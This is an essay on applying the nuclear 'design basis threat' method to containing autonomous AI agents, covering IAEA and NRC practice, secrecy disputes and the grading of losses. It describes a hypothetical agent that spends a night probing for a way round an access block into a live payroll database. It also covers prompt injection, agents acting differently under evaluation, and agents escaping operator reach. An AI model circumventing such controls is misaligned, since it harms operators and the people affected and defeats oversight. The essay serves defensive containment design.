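# Choosing a design basis threat for containing autonomous software agents

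## What a design basis threat is and why containing agents calls for one

A design basis threat is a written description of the adversary that a protection system must withstand. The term comes from nuclear security. Regulators specify how many attackers a power plant must be prepared for, what those attackers carry and know, and whether someone on the staff helps them. The plant's operator must then show that its fences, guards and computers can withstand such an attack. Someone must also decide what to guard against when companies and laboratories build barriers around autonomous software agents, which are AI systems that work through long tasks without anyone approving each step.

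*National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the standard definition of a design basis threat in its glossary. It is the attributes and characteristics of potential adversaries, inside or outside the organisation, who might attempt theft or sabotage, and against whom engineers design and evaluate a physical protection system. An attribute is one stated property, such as a number of people, a type of tool or a level of knowledge. Designers and those who test their work use the same description, so neither group can quietly assume a weaker attacker than the other. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had such descriptions in its regulations since 1979, and it requires plants to defend against the threats described with "high assurance". Its rule,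 revised after September 11, 2001, covers several coordinated groups of attackers, suicide attacks and cyber threats.

People buy other kinds of protection on similar terms. A jeweller's safe may carry a rating of fifteen minutes against a burglar with ordinary power tools. A burglar with a cutting torch and more time will get in, so the jeweller also pays for an alarm that brings the police within fifteen minutes. When a town chooses the height of a river wall, it decides which floods the wall must hold back and which will require evacuation.

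No system can withstand every threat, because each barrier costs money and gets in the way of work, and a strong enough attacker could defeat any of them. Every design therefore has a limit on the threats it is built to withstand. If nobody writes that limit down, each engineer sets it alone, and the whole system is only as strong as the weakest guess. Threats above the limit are "beyond the design basis", which means they are possible but stronger than what the operator must withstand alone. For nuclear sites, the IAEA assigns prime responsibility for those threats to the state.

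### A list of attacks, an accident, a probability

In the IAEA's approach, a design basis threat describes an adversary's attributes rather than listing possible attacks. Authorities begin with a threat assessment, a wide survey of credible threats that also does not aim to describe specific attacks. They select the design basis threat from this survey, and the operator then works out how an adversary with those attributes might attack its particular site. The agency's model statement is a table to fill in, with rows for the number of attackers, their funding, tools and tactics (stealth, force or both), the kind of insider who helps them and their ability to tamper with the supply chain. It has no row for a specific weakness at a site, such as a hole in the fence. Guards who have rehearsed a list of attacks can lose to one that isn't on it, but a description such as "eight people with power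 tools and a floor plan" still applies to that attack.

Nuclear safety engineers use a related term, the design basis accident. This is an accident that the designers postulate, such as a burst cooling pipe, and that the plant must survive without losing the systems that protect the public. Nobody intends an accident, so engineers can estimate its likelihood from failure rates. If each of two pumps is out of order one day in a hundred, and they fail independently, both are out one day in ten thousand. That calculation no longer holds against an attacker who knows about both pumps, since he can wait until one is under repair and disable the other.

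A design basis threat sets the attack a plant must be able to defend against, without forecasting whether that attack will happen. In the threat assessment, the IAEA asks authorities to characterise how likely various adversary actions are, but the model table has no field for likelihood. Authorities may include capabilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated, and they may raise the assumed level out of caution or lower it because of cost. A statement that names eight attackers therefore means that the plant must be able to defend against eight, not that a group of eight is probable or that a group of nine will never come.

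### What agents are and what holds them in

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency define agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) as systems that can interact with an environment, take in information and act on their own to pursue a specified goal. They call these systems "super intelligence agents". An agent typically consists of a generative AI model and software that connects the model to tools. Some systems contain many sub-agents and a program that coordinates them.

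What an agent can do depends heavily on the tools and access it is given. A coding agent usually gets tools (a command line, a program that runs tests), credentials (the keys or tokens that open the company's code store), some network access for downloading software, and a memory that keeps notes from earlier work. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies made privileges a central concern of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026). In one of their examples, a company gives an agent write access to every device's file system so that it can install updates. Someone then asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs even though the person asking is outside the privileged IT group.

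A containment system is everything that limits what an agent can reach or do. The layers that matter most, several of which NIST, NSA and CISA recommend in some form, work roughly like this:

- Isolation puts the agent in an environment of its own, often a disposable machine that the operator destroys after one job. The common word for this is a sandbox.
- Permissions restrict the agent to the files, systems and tools that its task needs.
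- Network limits let it connect only to addresses on an approved list, through a gateway that records the traffic.
- Monitoring looks for activity that the operator did not expect.
- Shutdown lets the operator block or stop the agent quickly once monitoring has found something.

Operators also write instructions that set out the task and its limits. These instructions are useful, but they don't enforce the limits they describe. *Securing AI testing environments* (ASD's ACSC, November 2026) warns organisations against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards inside the model. Multiple layers help most when they work differently. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) proposed combining dissimilar mechanisms so that a flaw in any one would not compromise the whole container.

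### Secure against what?

A hypothetical payroll company has one coding agent. The agent works in a disposable machine on a copy of the company's code. It can download packages from one approved server, and an engineer reads its log every morning at nine. The head of engineering tells the board that the sandbox is secure.

On Monday the agent misreads a request to tidy up the project and deletes a folder of tax tables. The engineer sees this in the log, throws the machine away and starts a new one from the clean copy. The company loses half a day's work.

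On Thursday afternoon, a task requires a file that the agent's account cannot open. Over the next eleven hours, the agent tries about four hundred other ways to reach it, most of which look harmless individually. At three in the morning, one works because a contractor left a setting open in the spring, and the agent reaches the live payroll database. Nobody reads the log for another six hours.

The sandbox was the same on both days. It held on Monday against an agent that made mistakes and stopped when something blocked it, but failed on Thursday against an agent that kept searching for a way round. When the board heard that the sandbox was "secure", it could not tell which kind of agent the claim assumed. If the head of engineering had said "secure against an agent that makes mistakes but does not look for ways round a block", a board member would probably have asked why anyone should expect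 the agent not to look.

Researchers who study test environments make much the same demand. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) models a sandbox as eight components, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R): the system under test, its environment, the boundary, the experimenter-controlled inputs and disturbances, the monitors, the means of intervention, the preserved evidence and the residual risk. Residual risk is whatever the other seven leave uncovered, including untested combinations. The paper adds a weakest-link rule: a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. The payroll company could confidently restore a deleted folder, but it had never tested a night of persistent searching, so under this rule the general claim "secure" had no support.

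Some technical work already states which threat it defends against. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), for example, considers an attacker who can plant text in an agent's inputs, poison its knowledge base or publish malicious plug-ins, but who knows nothing about the model that screens this material and does not adapt the attack to it. The paper explicitly excludes attackers who do adapt. That is a large exclusion, but because it is stated, readers can discount the results accordingly. The attacker is also an outsider working through the agent, whereas no outsider was involved at the payroll company on Thursday night.

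### Where agents strain the nuclear idea

The operators of a nuclear site want to keep most of their adversaries out, but an agent is inside because somebody needs its work. The payroll company could make its agent harmless by taking away the code and the tools, but then it would have no reason to run the agent.

The nearest nuclear category is the insider, which the IAEA defines as an individual with authorised access who could commit, or help others to commit, criminal or intentional unauthorised acts. The IAEA describes two ways of becoming one: an adversary gets hired in order to exploit the access later, or an existing employee develops a harmful intention. An agent has the access but need not follow either path to cause harm. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a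 reboot. For containing agents, the useful definition of an insider is therefore a person or agent whose harmful acts start from access that somebody legitimately gave them, whatever their intention.

An outsider can also take over an agent and use its access by planting instructions in material the agent reads. NIST, NSA and CISA separate the two cases by cause. They define a "control incident" as involving significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, and they count an action that results from planted instructions as instructed. The distinction is useful for investigators, but a containment system has to cope with both cases, which may look identical at the moment an agent opens the wrong database.

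The division between accident and threat is less clear for agents than for nuclear plants. In a nuclear plant, a burst pipe and an armed raid have different causes. At the payroll company, the same agent, with the same credentials, caused both Monday's blunder and Thursday's intrusion. It makes more sense to cover accidental damage and deliberate circumvention in one statement, each with its own attributes, than to write two documents and argue over which one an incident belongs to.

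Agents also differ from human insiders in how easily their numbers can grow. Each extra human insider has to be recruited and might reveal the plot, but an operator can start a thousand copies of an agent in a morning. A weakness in the underlying model is present in every copy, so their failures are not independent, and multiplying small probabilities gives the wrong answer, much as it does with the attacker and the two pumps. Copies that can communicate may also spread an error or a planted instruction among themselves. An operator can, however, run the same test on an agent thousands of times, which a nuclear site cannot do with terrorists. The results need some caution because ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents built on language models may behave differently during an evaluation.

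An agent's attributes can also change the day the operator installs a new model, even if its job title, tools and credentials stay the same, whereas human attackers will still need sleep next year and will still be limited in what they can carry. Some rows of the nuclear table, such as willingness to die, don't apply to software, and the table needs new ones, such as speed and the number of hours an agent can keep trying.

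### No published example under this name

As of early December 2026, no AI operator or regulator appears to have published a design basis threat for contained agents under that name. This is not very surprising, given that Lackner and Kara (2025) observed in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that AI developers and nuclear security experts had so far had little contact. The meetings they drew on dealt with criminals using AI against nuclear sites rather than with containing agents.

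Threat models exist under other names, and the one closest in form to a design basis threat concerns the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. RAND, a research organisation, produced it to give developers and policymakers a shared language for threats and security levels. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report grades attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced nation states, examines 38 ways of attacking and defines five levels of security. Developers have adopted at least the general idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it studied commits to protecting weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves. But the RAND levels cover only the theft of weights, whoever the thief is, so a company could meet the highest level without addressing an agent that searches its way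 into a payroll database.

On containment itself, governments have mostly recommended controls. After agents in one of its tests acted against real people, the UK's AI Security Institute described tighter internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Australian guidance of November makes threat modelling a key action, but only for test environments, not for agents in production.

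The closest thing to an official design assumption is one item in the American document, which *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests. In this voluntary guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to build their controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. If the payroll company had followed this advice, it would have expected what happened on Thursday. But the advice doesn't specify how many agents to plan for, what access they start with, how long they have or the upper limit of their skill, so an engineer would still have to guess whether reading the log once a day is enough.

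## How nuclear authorities write a design basis threat

Nuclear authorities use a set procedure to decide how many human attackers a site must plan for, what access those attackers have and what they can do. The IAEA describes the procedure in a 2021 guide. States are not required to follow the guide, but the IAEA says the series of security guidance it belongs to is widely applied.

### From assessment to statement

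The procedure has five steps. First, the government assigns responsibilities, because intelligence agencies, police, the nuclear regulator and site operators each hold part of the information. Second, the authorities assess the threat. They collect intelligence, incident reports, open sources and accounts of attacks on other infrastructure, judge how reliable each item is, and describe every credible adversary. The guide lists twenty kinds of attribute to consider, from motive and funding to knowledge of a site's security plans. Third, the responsible authority condenses this material into a threat statement. Fourth, the regulator applies the statement. Fifth, the authorities keep it current by reviewing it regularly and after major events.

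The third step requires most of the judgement, and the guide divides it into five tasks. Suppose a country has one research reactor, and its assessment describes three groups: a militia of twelve with rifles and no technical knowledge, a gang of four burglars who pay employees for information, and activists who climb fences to hang banners.

1. Screening: the authority drops any group that lacks the ability or the will to cause an unacceptable release of radiation, which here removes the activists.
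2. Collating: it sorts the remaining groups into types and gives each type a set of attributes. The IAEA warns against simply adding up the worst features of every group. Twelve riflemen who are also expert burglars with a paid insider belong in the statement only if such a group could realistically exist.
3. Adjusting: it raises or lowers the assumed capabilities for reasons of policy, such as caution or cost.
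4. Tailoring: it fits the attributes to the particular site. If the reactor stands beside a river, the statement may need an entry for boats.
5. Finalising: other authorities and the affected operators comment, and one designated authority decides on the content.

The authority considers cost only in the third task. If it keeps good records, a later reader can therefore see what it believed about the adversary before it considered the budget.

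American regulators handle the fourth task differently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that introduced the current rule, includes a public comment arguing that every plant needs its own threat because locations and surrounding populations differ. The Commission disagreed, and it applies one threat to all comparable facilities and expects each operator to deal with local conditions in its security plan. A uniform threat makes plants easier to compare, but a tailored one means a desert plant doesn't have to pay for defences against boats. A company with several agents has the same choice. It could keep one description of how its agents behave and change only the entry for access, since a coding agent and a customer-service agent may run on the same model with very different tools.

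### The model table

The guide's model statement has one column for armed adversaries and one for unarmed, and the first rows ask whether each would attempt theft or sabotage. The main attributes, in shortened form, are these:

| Attribute | What the authority enters |
|---|---|
| Number | A number of people |
| Funding | Low or high |
| Insider support | Active or passive, violent or non-violent |
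| Tactics | Stealth, force or both |
| Planning | Ability to stage a diversion, to attack in several small groups at once, or to combine physical and cyber attack; knowledge of the site's layout |
| Tools | Power tools, hand tools, tools already on the site |
| Cyber skills | Deceiving staff, using commercial tools, writing new ones; knowledge of office systems, industrial controls or the site's own IT |
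| Persistence | Long-term effort, repeated attacks or both |

Authorities choose most of these entries from a short list. "High" funding could mean a hundred thousand dollars or a hundred million, so two authorities might fill in the row identically with different adversaries in mind. The persistence row appears only in the table's cyber attack section, and it has no unit of time. Nuclear authorities may have little need for one, because an armed raid is usually short. The payroll company would have needed one, because its agent got through after eleven hours of trying.

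### Who works out the defences

A regulator can use a finished threat statement in two ways. Under performance-based rules, it gives the statement to the operator. The operator works out how such an adversary might attack its site, designs defences and describes them in a security plan, which the regulator evaluates before the site may run. Under prescriptive rules, the regulator keeps the threat information to itself, works out the attacks and countermeasures, and orders every operator in a category to install the same measures. The IAEA calls the document behind prescriptive rules a "representative threat statement". Authorities usually prepare it less rigorously than a design basis threat, and they don't tailor it to a site.

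If a regulator had ordered every company to read its agents' logs once a day, the payroll company would have complied, and the agent would still have reached the live database. A performance-based regulator might instead have described an agent that keeps trying for twelve hours, and required the company to notice it before it reached live data. Comparing those twelve hours with the twenty-four between log readings would have shown that the plan could fail.

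The IAEA recommends that states consider a design basis threat for the nuclear risks with the worst consequences, which are theft of the most sensitive material and sabotage that could cause a large release of radiation. It also suggests one for lesser targets if the threat assessment identifies a group known to intend an attack or a very capable group whose intentions are unclear, or if there is too little reliable data. Prescriptive rules suit materials and sites where an attack would do less harm. Many states could reasonably combine the two approaches.

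Performance-based rules require more money and expertise from both the regulator and the operator. The regulator needs people who can write the design basis threat and judge an unusual design, and the operator needs people who can turn a table of attributes into a working defence. In return, the operator can spend its budget on the threats that matter at its own site, and everyone can have more confidence in the result. Prescriptive rules require much less analysis from the operator, but it may have to buy measures that do little for its site. The IAEA gives no figures for either approach.

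The United States has mixed the two. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), each plant develops its own defensive strategy against the common threat, and the NRC reviews and approves the plans. But the NRC has also set fixed requirements, including at least ten armed responders and a minimum level of outdoor lighting. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would remove both. The NRC argues that modern sensors detect intruders better than a guard can at the required level of light. Prescriptive rules can become outdated in this way, and a list of controls for agents could become outdated much faster if it relies on the limits of one generation of models.

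The Commission estimates that the whole package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount rate. The package also covers matters such as drug testing and background checks, so the estimate does not show what operators would save by employing fewer guards. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objected that the aim was simply to save reactor owners money, and that owners could dramatically weaken the protection of their reactors.

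Under the proposal, plants would still have to defend against the design basis threat, but the size of the guard force would depend on the operator's own analysis and on whether an inspector could find a mistake in it. A fixed minimum of ten guards is crude, but it limits the harm from an optimistic analysis. The proposal would also replace the "high assurance" standard with "reasonable assurance". The Commission decided in 2016 that the two were functionally equivalent.

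A company running agents can combine the approaches without a regulator. Its security team could require a standard set of controls for agents that only draft text, and do the full analysis for any agent that can reach the payroll system. This takes fewer specialists than analysing every agent, but someone still has to check that the agents classed as low-consequence have no route to anything important.

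### The public text of the American rule

The American design basis threat is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, which lawyers cite as 10 CFR 73.1. It contains two threats, one for radiological sabotage and one for the theft or diversion of significant quantities of weapons-usable nuclear material. The sabotage threat includes:

- an outside attack by force, stealth or deception, in which the attackers may come as one group, several groups, separate individuals or a mixture, through one entrance or many;
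- well-trained attackers, "willing to kill or be killed", who know enough to find the equipment they need to hit;
- knowledgeable insiders who pass on information, take an active part (by disabling alarms, for example), or both;
- hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy, as well as explosives and incapacitating agents;
- land and water vehicles that carry the attackers and their equipment;
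- an internal threat, listed separately from insiders who help an outside attack;
- a bomb in a land vehicle or a boat, possibly coordinated with an outside attack;
- a cyber attack.

The theft threat is almost word for word the same as the sabotage threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said in 2007 that the differences are in guidance that is not public. Facilities that handle the most sensitive material have to defend against both threats, while power plants have to defend only against sabotage, because spent fuel is too bulky, hot and radioactive to attract thieves.

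The rule describes the attackers' guns in much more detail than cyber attack, whose entry is three words long. In its 2007 explanation, the Commission added that a cyber attacker could exploit weaknesses in a site's computers to alter or destroy data, block access or stop equipment from working. Neither the rule nor the explanation covers the attacker's skill, tools or time, so the IAEA's table would be more useful to an operator of software agents.

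The earlier version of the rule limited attackers to "several persons" for sabotage and a "small group" for theft, and their weapons to those "up to and including" hand-held automatic ones. The Commission removed these phrases in 2007 to give itself more flexibility and because it found words such as "several" too subjective to be useful. The public text now names kinds of threat without setting an upper limit on the number of attackers. Nobody can design a defence against an unlimited number, so the limit has to be written down somewhere else.

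### Why the numbers are secret

The details are in the Commission's adversary characteristics documents. These contain classified material or "Safeguards Information", an American category for sensitive but unclassified security details, and only people with clearance and a need to know may read them. The IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009), the predecessor of the current guide, explains that a design basis threat would itself be valuable to an attacker because engineers use it to design and evaluate the defences. A group that learned a plant had prepared for eight attackers could bring more. Much of the material also comes from intelligence, whose sources need protection.

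Critics have objected to this secrecy since the Commission tightened the design basis threat by order in April 2003. The Center for Effective Government's *NRC Secrecy Unlikely to Lead to Security for Neighbors* (2003) complained that keeping even the unclassified parts secret freed the industry from accountability and scrutiny. The Center's *Nuclear Commission Avoids Accountability in Secret Rule Change* reported that two citizen groups, Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, went to a federal appeals court, arguing that the Commission had acted illegally by changing the requirements without public participation.

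The dispute continued when the Commission turned the orders into a regulation. Some commenters accused it of secret rulemaking, since it could later change the specifics without telling the public. They also objected that the industry's trade association had seen the draft documents. The industry also objected, because it wanted the Commission to incorporate the secret documents into the rule so that operators would have a say when the details changed.

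The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that the public text contains every legal requirement for plants, and that the secret documents are only guidance, which an agency may change without public comment. It had shared the drafts with the trade association and the states of New Jersey and Illinois because they had clearance and needed the information. The public had still been able to comment on numbers of attackers and types of weapons. The Commission did agree that future changes to the secret documents would require a documented evaluation.

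The legal argument may be sound, but calling the documents "guidance" understates their practical importance, because they contain the details that the public text leaves out. The record partly supports the Commission on public participation. The Commission received 919 comments and credited them with one substantive change, the explicit mention of cyber attack, so outsiders could influence which kinds of threat the rule names.

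Outsiders could not tell whether the level was high enough because the Commission would not reveal how many attackers it assumed, though it publicly discussed whether September 11 counted as one attack or four. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a citizen group, had asked for protection against at least nineteen attackers, the number on that day. A later note on the group's copy of an article by Hirsch, Lochbaum and Lyman (2003), *The NRC's Dirty Little Secret*, relies on press reports for its claim that the Commission chose a far smaller number.

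Secrecy can also protect an agency from embarrassment. In a letter to the Commission's chairman, the watchdog group POGO (2006) described a Department of Energy film about the weapons that terrorists regularly use. According to the letter, the commissioners argued that the department should classify the film, but they should have strengthened their own requirements instead. This is one critic's account, but the public could not compare the weapons in the film with those in the secret documents.

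Reviewers with clearance offer a partial solution. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, examined the Commission's process for revising the threat and found it generally logical and well defined, although it recommended improvements. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS Comments on Threat Assumptions for Dry Cask Security* describes how a critic with a security clearance asked to see a restricted draft on threats to stored spent fuel. To the critic's surprise, the Commission agreed and accepted comments through non-public channels. An AI company could likewise show its full threat statement to outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. The public would still have to trust those reviewers, so the company should not be the only one choosing them.

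### When the contained agent can read the statement

Nuclear secrecy depends on keeping the document away from the adversary. American plants may currently store Safeguards Information only on standalone computers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes to let people view it from networked computers through remote-desktop systems that keep the files off unapproved machines. The draft guidance also suggests precautions for when people discuss this information on calls, such as turning off automatic transcription.

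A company that runs agents is in a much weaker position, because its coding agent may already have permission to read the code repository, the internal wiki and the ticket system, where engineers would normally put a threat statement.

How much an agent could gain from reading the design basis threat depends on the entry. A human group that learns the assumed number of attackers can recruit more people, but an agent that learns the assumed number of copies cannot add to them if only the operator can start new ones. The agent could make more use of an entry stating how many failed attempts set off an alarm. An agent that poses a threat only through its mistakes would gain nothing from either entry.

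The operator therefore has most reason to hide details of its defences, such as alarm settings, known gaps and test scenarios. Test scenarios need particular care because the Australian agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

The American division into a public text and restricted details could also work for software agents. A general statement that the board, engineers and auditors can all read would describe the agents' assumed behaviour, access and persistence. The sensitive details would go into an annex on a system that no agent account can open. Unlike the Commission, the operator should put the assumed numbers in the general statement, because without them the board would again be told only that the sandbox is "secure".

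Even the annex may not stay secret. Engineers paste documents into agents to get summaries, and some will use an agent to draft the threat statement. An outsider could plant instructions that make an agent fetch the file. If the text becomes public, it could end up in the training data of later models, and the operator could not withdraw it.

The safer assumption is that the agent has read everything. The IAEA already lists knowledge of security plans among an adversary's attributes, so the operator can enter "knows this statement and the annex" in the table and design for that. Cryptographers have similarly held since the nineteenth century that a cipher should remain secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Restricting access to the annex is still worthwhile as an extra obstacle, as long as the defences do not depend on its secrecy.

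An agent can also damage a document it has no use for. The IAEA's definition of sensitive information covers unauthorised changes and destruction as well as disclosure. The payroll company's agent, which deleted the tax tables by mistake, could have deleted a folder of security documents just as easily. A changed figure would be worse than a missing file, because engineers might keep designing to it without noticing the change. Even an operator that lets agents read the statement should keep the master copy where no agent account can write to it.

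## Step one: decide which losses containment must prevent

Before an operator can say how capable an agent it should plan for, it has to decide what it wants to prevent. Nuclear authorities settle this first, because their screening drops every group that could not, or would not, cause an unacceptable consequence. The definition of that consequence determines which adversaries remain, and so how many guards, barriers and tests the site needs. (Some safety engineers work from the losses alone and never fix an adversary, but a design basis threat needs both.)

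In the example of the research reactor, screening removed only the activists. If the authority had defined the loss as an unplanned shutdown, it would have kept them, since a single climber on the roof might cause one. If it had counted only a release large enough to force the nearest town to evacuate, the four burglars might have been removed too, and there would have been less reason to worry about employees who take bribes.

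### A proposal to redefine sabotage

American regulators are considering a change of this kind. Nuclear power plants currently have to protect against significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel. A rule that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed on June 26 would instead require them to prevent any release of radioactive material that would expose a person at specified distances from the reactor to more than 25 rem (0.25 sievert), a limit taken from existing licensing rules.

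Suppose attackers disable both cooling pumps at a plant. The fuel begins to melt after three hours, and the dose outside the fence would pass the limit after ten. Operators need five hours to restore cooling with a spare pump and hoses. The attack succeeds under the present aim, because the core is already melting when the water arrives, but fails under the proposed aim, because the dose has not yet passed the limit.

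The proposal combines this aim with the idea of an "achievable target set". A target set is a group of equipment and operator actions that attackers would have to defeat together to cause the loss, such as the two pumps and the hoses. It is achievable if the adversary in the design basis threat is capable of defeating it, if staff could not put things right in time once the attackers can no longer interfere, and if the dose would then irreversibly exceed the limit. Each plant that adopts the new aim would analyse its own target sets, with one of three results:

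- The plant has an achievable target set, and all the physical protection rules apply.
- The plant has none, but only because it counts "active measures" such as guards, alarms or operators with hoses. The rules still apply, but the plant can limit its protection to making sure that those measures will work during an attack.
- The plant has none even without active measures, perhaps because its fuel stays cool without pumps. It would be exempt from most of the physical protection rules and could skip psychological assessments of its staff. Rules on cyber security and drug testing would still apply where relevant.

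The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main technical reason is that some new reactors have no conventional core, so the term "core damage" may not apply to them. An executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 also directs the Commission to reduce unnecessary burdens in its security rules and to respond to credible risks. In the Commission's press release *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), chairman Ho K. Nieh said the rule would do this "without compromising security".

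The whole package would save an estimated $45 million to $52 million a year, almost all of it for the industry rather than the Commission.

The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that cause severe damage and release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where part of a reactor core melted but little radiation reached the public. In September, Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, made the point again in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (2026). He wrote that terrorists could cause a meltdown as severe as Three Mile Island and the Commission would not consider it radiological sabotage, because the projected doses would fall within the limits.

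The Commission points out that today's plants would meet the new aim just by continuing to prevent core damage. But they could also switch to the new analysis, and the critics worry about the plants that would. The Commission seems unsure how much the change is needed. It asked the public whether the new aim would benefit future plants, since a separate rule already gives new designs a flexible aim.

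A dose limit has the advantage of describing harm to the public directly and applying to any design. But core damage comes earlier in the sequence, so a plant that prevents it does not have to rely on the reactor building staying intact or on a calculation of where the wind would carry a release. The dose limit also leaves out losses that matter to other people. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island never ran again, and Lyman warns that a successful attack could set back the whole industry for generations. For existing plants, the critics have the stronger argument, because "core damage" has a clear meaning there and aiming to prevent it provides a useful margin of safety.

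The Commission appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated in September and based on the Commission's planning website, gave January 12, 2027, as the planned date. On October 28, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) reported that the Commission had finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. That was a different rule, which covers the use of government test data in licence applications.

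### Losses that agents can cause

Operators of agents have no regulator to define the loss, so they have to write their own list. These seven kinds of loss are a reasonable start. The examples assume that the payroll company also runs an agent that answers customers' emails.

| Loss | Example at the payroll company | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed data | An agent deletes the tax tables | Yes, if a copy survives somewhere the agent could not reach |
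| Unauthorised change to production systems | An agent alters the live program that calculates pay | Yes, if engineers know what the program looked like before, but payments already made are harder to correct |
| Harm to outside parties | An agent tells a client's staff that they have lost their jobs | Only in part, through apologies and compensation |
| Leaked secrets | Salaries and passwords appear on a public website | It can replace the passwords, but it cannot make the salaries private again |
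| Copied model weights | A model that the company trained ends up on a stranger's server | No |
| An agent running outside the operator's reach | A copy of the agent runs on a machine that the company cannot switch off | Only if whoever controls the machine helps |
| Corrupted work that goes unnoticed | A small error in the overtime formula underpays two hundred people for a year | Yes, once someone finds it, though each month adds to the repair |

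A company that rents its model from a supplier can usually leave out the weights, since it never holds them. The supplier cannot.

The list is longer than a nuclear operator would need for its computers. The Commission's cyber security rule requires plants to protect certain systems against attacks that harm the integrity or confidentiality of data, deny access to it, or disrupt equipment. That wording would cover the deleted tables, the altered program and the leaked salaries, but not the emails about lost jobs or the copy running elsewhere, because the harm in those cases happens outside the operator's own systems.

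A company also has a reason to leave such harm off its list. The board will think of destroyed data unprompted, because the company would pay for it. Clients' employees would bear most of the harm from a false dismissal notice or a year of underpaid overtime, and none of them sits on the board. In nuclear security, a public regulator defines the loss partly for this reason, and even there cost has put pressure on the definition. The payroll company could at least show its list to a few clients before the board approves it, and keep a dated record of anything the board removes.

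### Why escape is too narrow

An agent can harm outsiders without escaping, so the list of losses should cover more than escape. Many people would put escape at the top of the list, or make it the whole list. Escape usually means that an agent gets past a technical boundary, such as the wall of its sandbox. The email agent can reach thousands of people without doing that, because the company gave it a mailbox and permission to use it, and the network gateway is set up to let its messages through. It could send false dismissal notices to a client's staff without crossing any boundary. A research agent with permission to browse the web could similarly overload a small charity's website with requests to approved addresses. Harm to outsiders is more than a theoretical concern, since the UK AI Security Institute had to redesign its tests after agents acted against real people.

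Escape is also too broad to define a loss. If an agent gets from its sandbox into an empty test server, the company may lose only an afternoon of an engineer's time. When the payroll agent reached the live database on Thursday night, the severity depended on whether it changed the records, copied them somewhere or only opened them.

There is still a good argument for watching the boundary, because any list of losses will be incomplete. A boundary that keeps an agent away from the payroll database also prevents harms that nobody thought to list, and engineers can test it fairly easily. Escape has much the same place in containment as core damage has in a nuclear plant, since it comes before many of the worst harms and stopping it early leaves time to deal with mistakes. The operator should therefore stop and investigate any agent that crosses the boundary, but keep the seven harms as the losses.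 A crossing is itself a loss only if the agent ends up running outside the operator's reach, because the operator can then no longer stop whatever it does next.

### Grading the losses

These losses range from a morning's lost work to the ruin of a company. Grading them means judging how much harm each one does and to whom, and whether the operator can undo it, how quickly and with whose help.

Three grades are probably enough for a small company. A low-grade loss stays inside the company, and engineers can undo it within a day, as they did with Monday's tax tables. A middle-grade loss takes longer to undo or requires outside help, as when a bank has to recall a day's wrong payments. Permanent but minor losses are also middle-grade. A high-grade loss is permanent and either seriously harms outsiders or threatens the company's survival. The exposure of forty thousand people's bank details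 on a public website would qualify. The company should grade specific losses rather than the seven kinds, because "destroyed data" could mean a scratch folder or every client record.

People tend to overestimate what they can undo. The Commission's proposal offers a useful check. A plant can count an operator's action, such as connecting the hoses, as part of its defences only if staff have enough time, a written procedure and regular training, the attackers cannot interfere, and the equipment is ready and reserved for the purpose. The same conditions work well for backups. If the agent can delete the backup, or nobody has practised restoring it, the company should not call the loss reversible. Restoration must also be fast enough, since three days is too long if wages are due tomorrow.

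The Commission also tells plants not to assume, when identifying target sets, that their guards will succeed, although plants may count the delay that guards cause. An operator should likewise grade each loss as if monitoring had missed it. Otherwise, the company could put a leak of bank details in the low grade because it expects to notice the leak, and then build weaker monitoring for it.

Some losses deserve a higher grade than their direct damage alone would justify. Deleting a log harms nobody directly, but without the log the company may not discover which records an agent changed. The Commission requires that no single act within the design basis threat can disable both of a plant's alarm stations. A containment system needs similar protection for its logs, backups and means of shutdown. Their loss should be graded at least as high as the worst loss they help to prevent or repair.

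### A threat statement for each grade

Each grade of loss needs its own threat statement because the grades call for very different levels of caution. For low-grade losses, the payroll company might plan only for an agent that makes mistakes, and a standard list of controls could be enough. For high-grade losses, it would plan for an agent that looks for ways round a block and keeps trying all night. If the company used a single statement, it would have to either require human approval every time an agent deletes a scratch file or guard bank details as lightly as scratch files.

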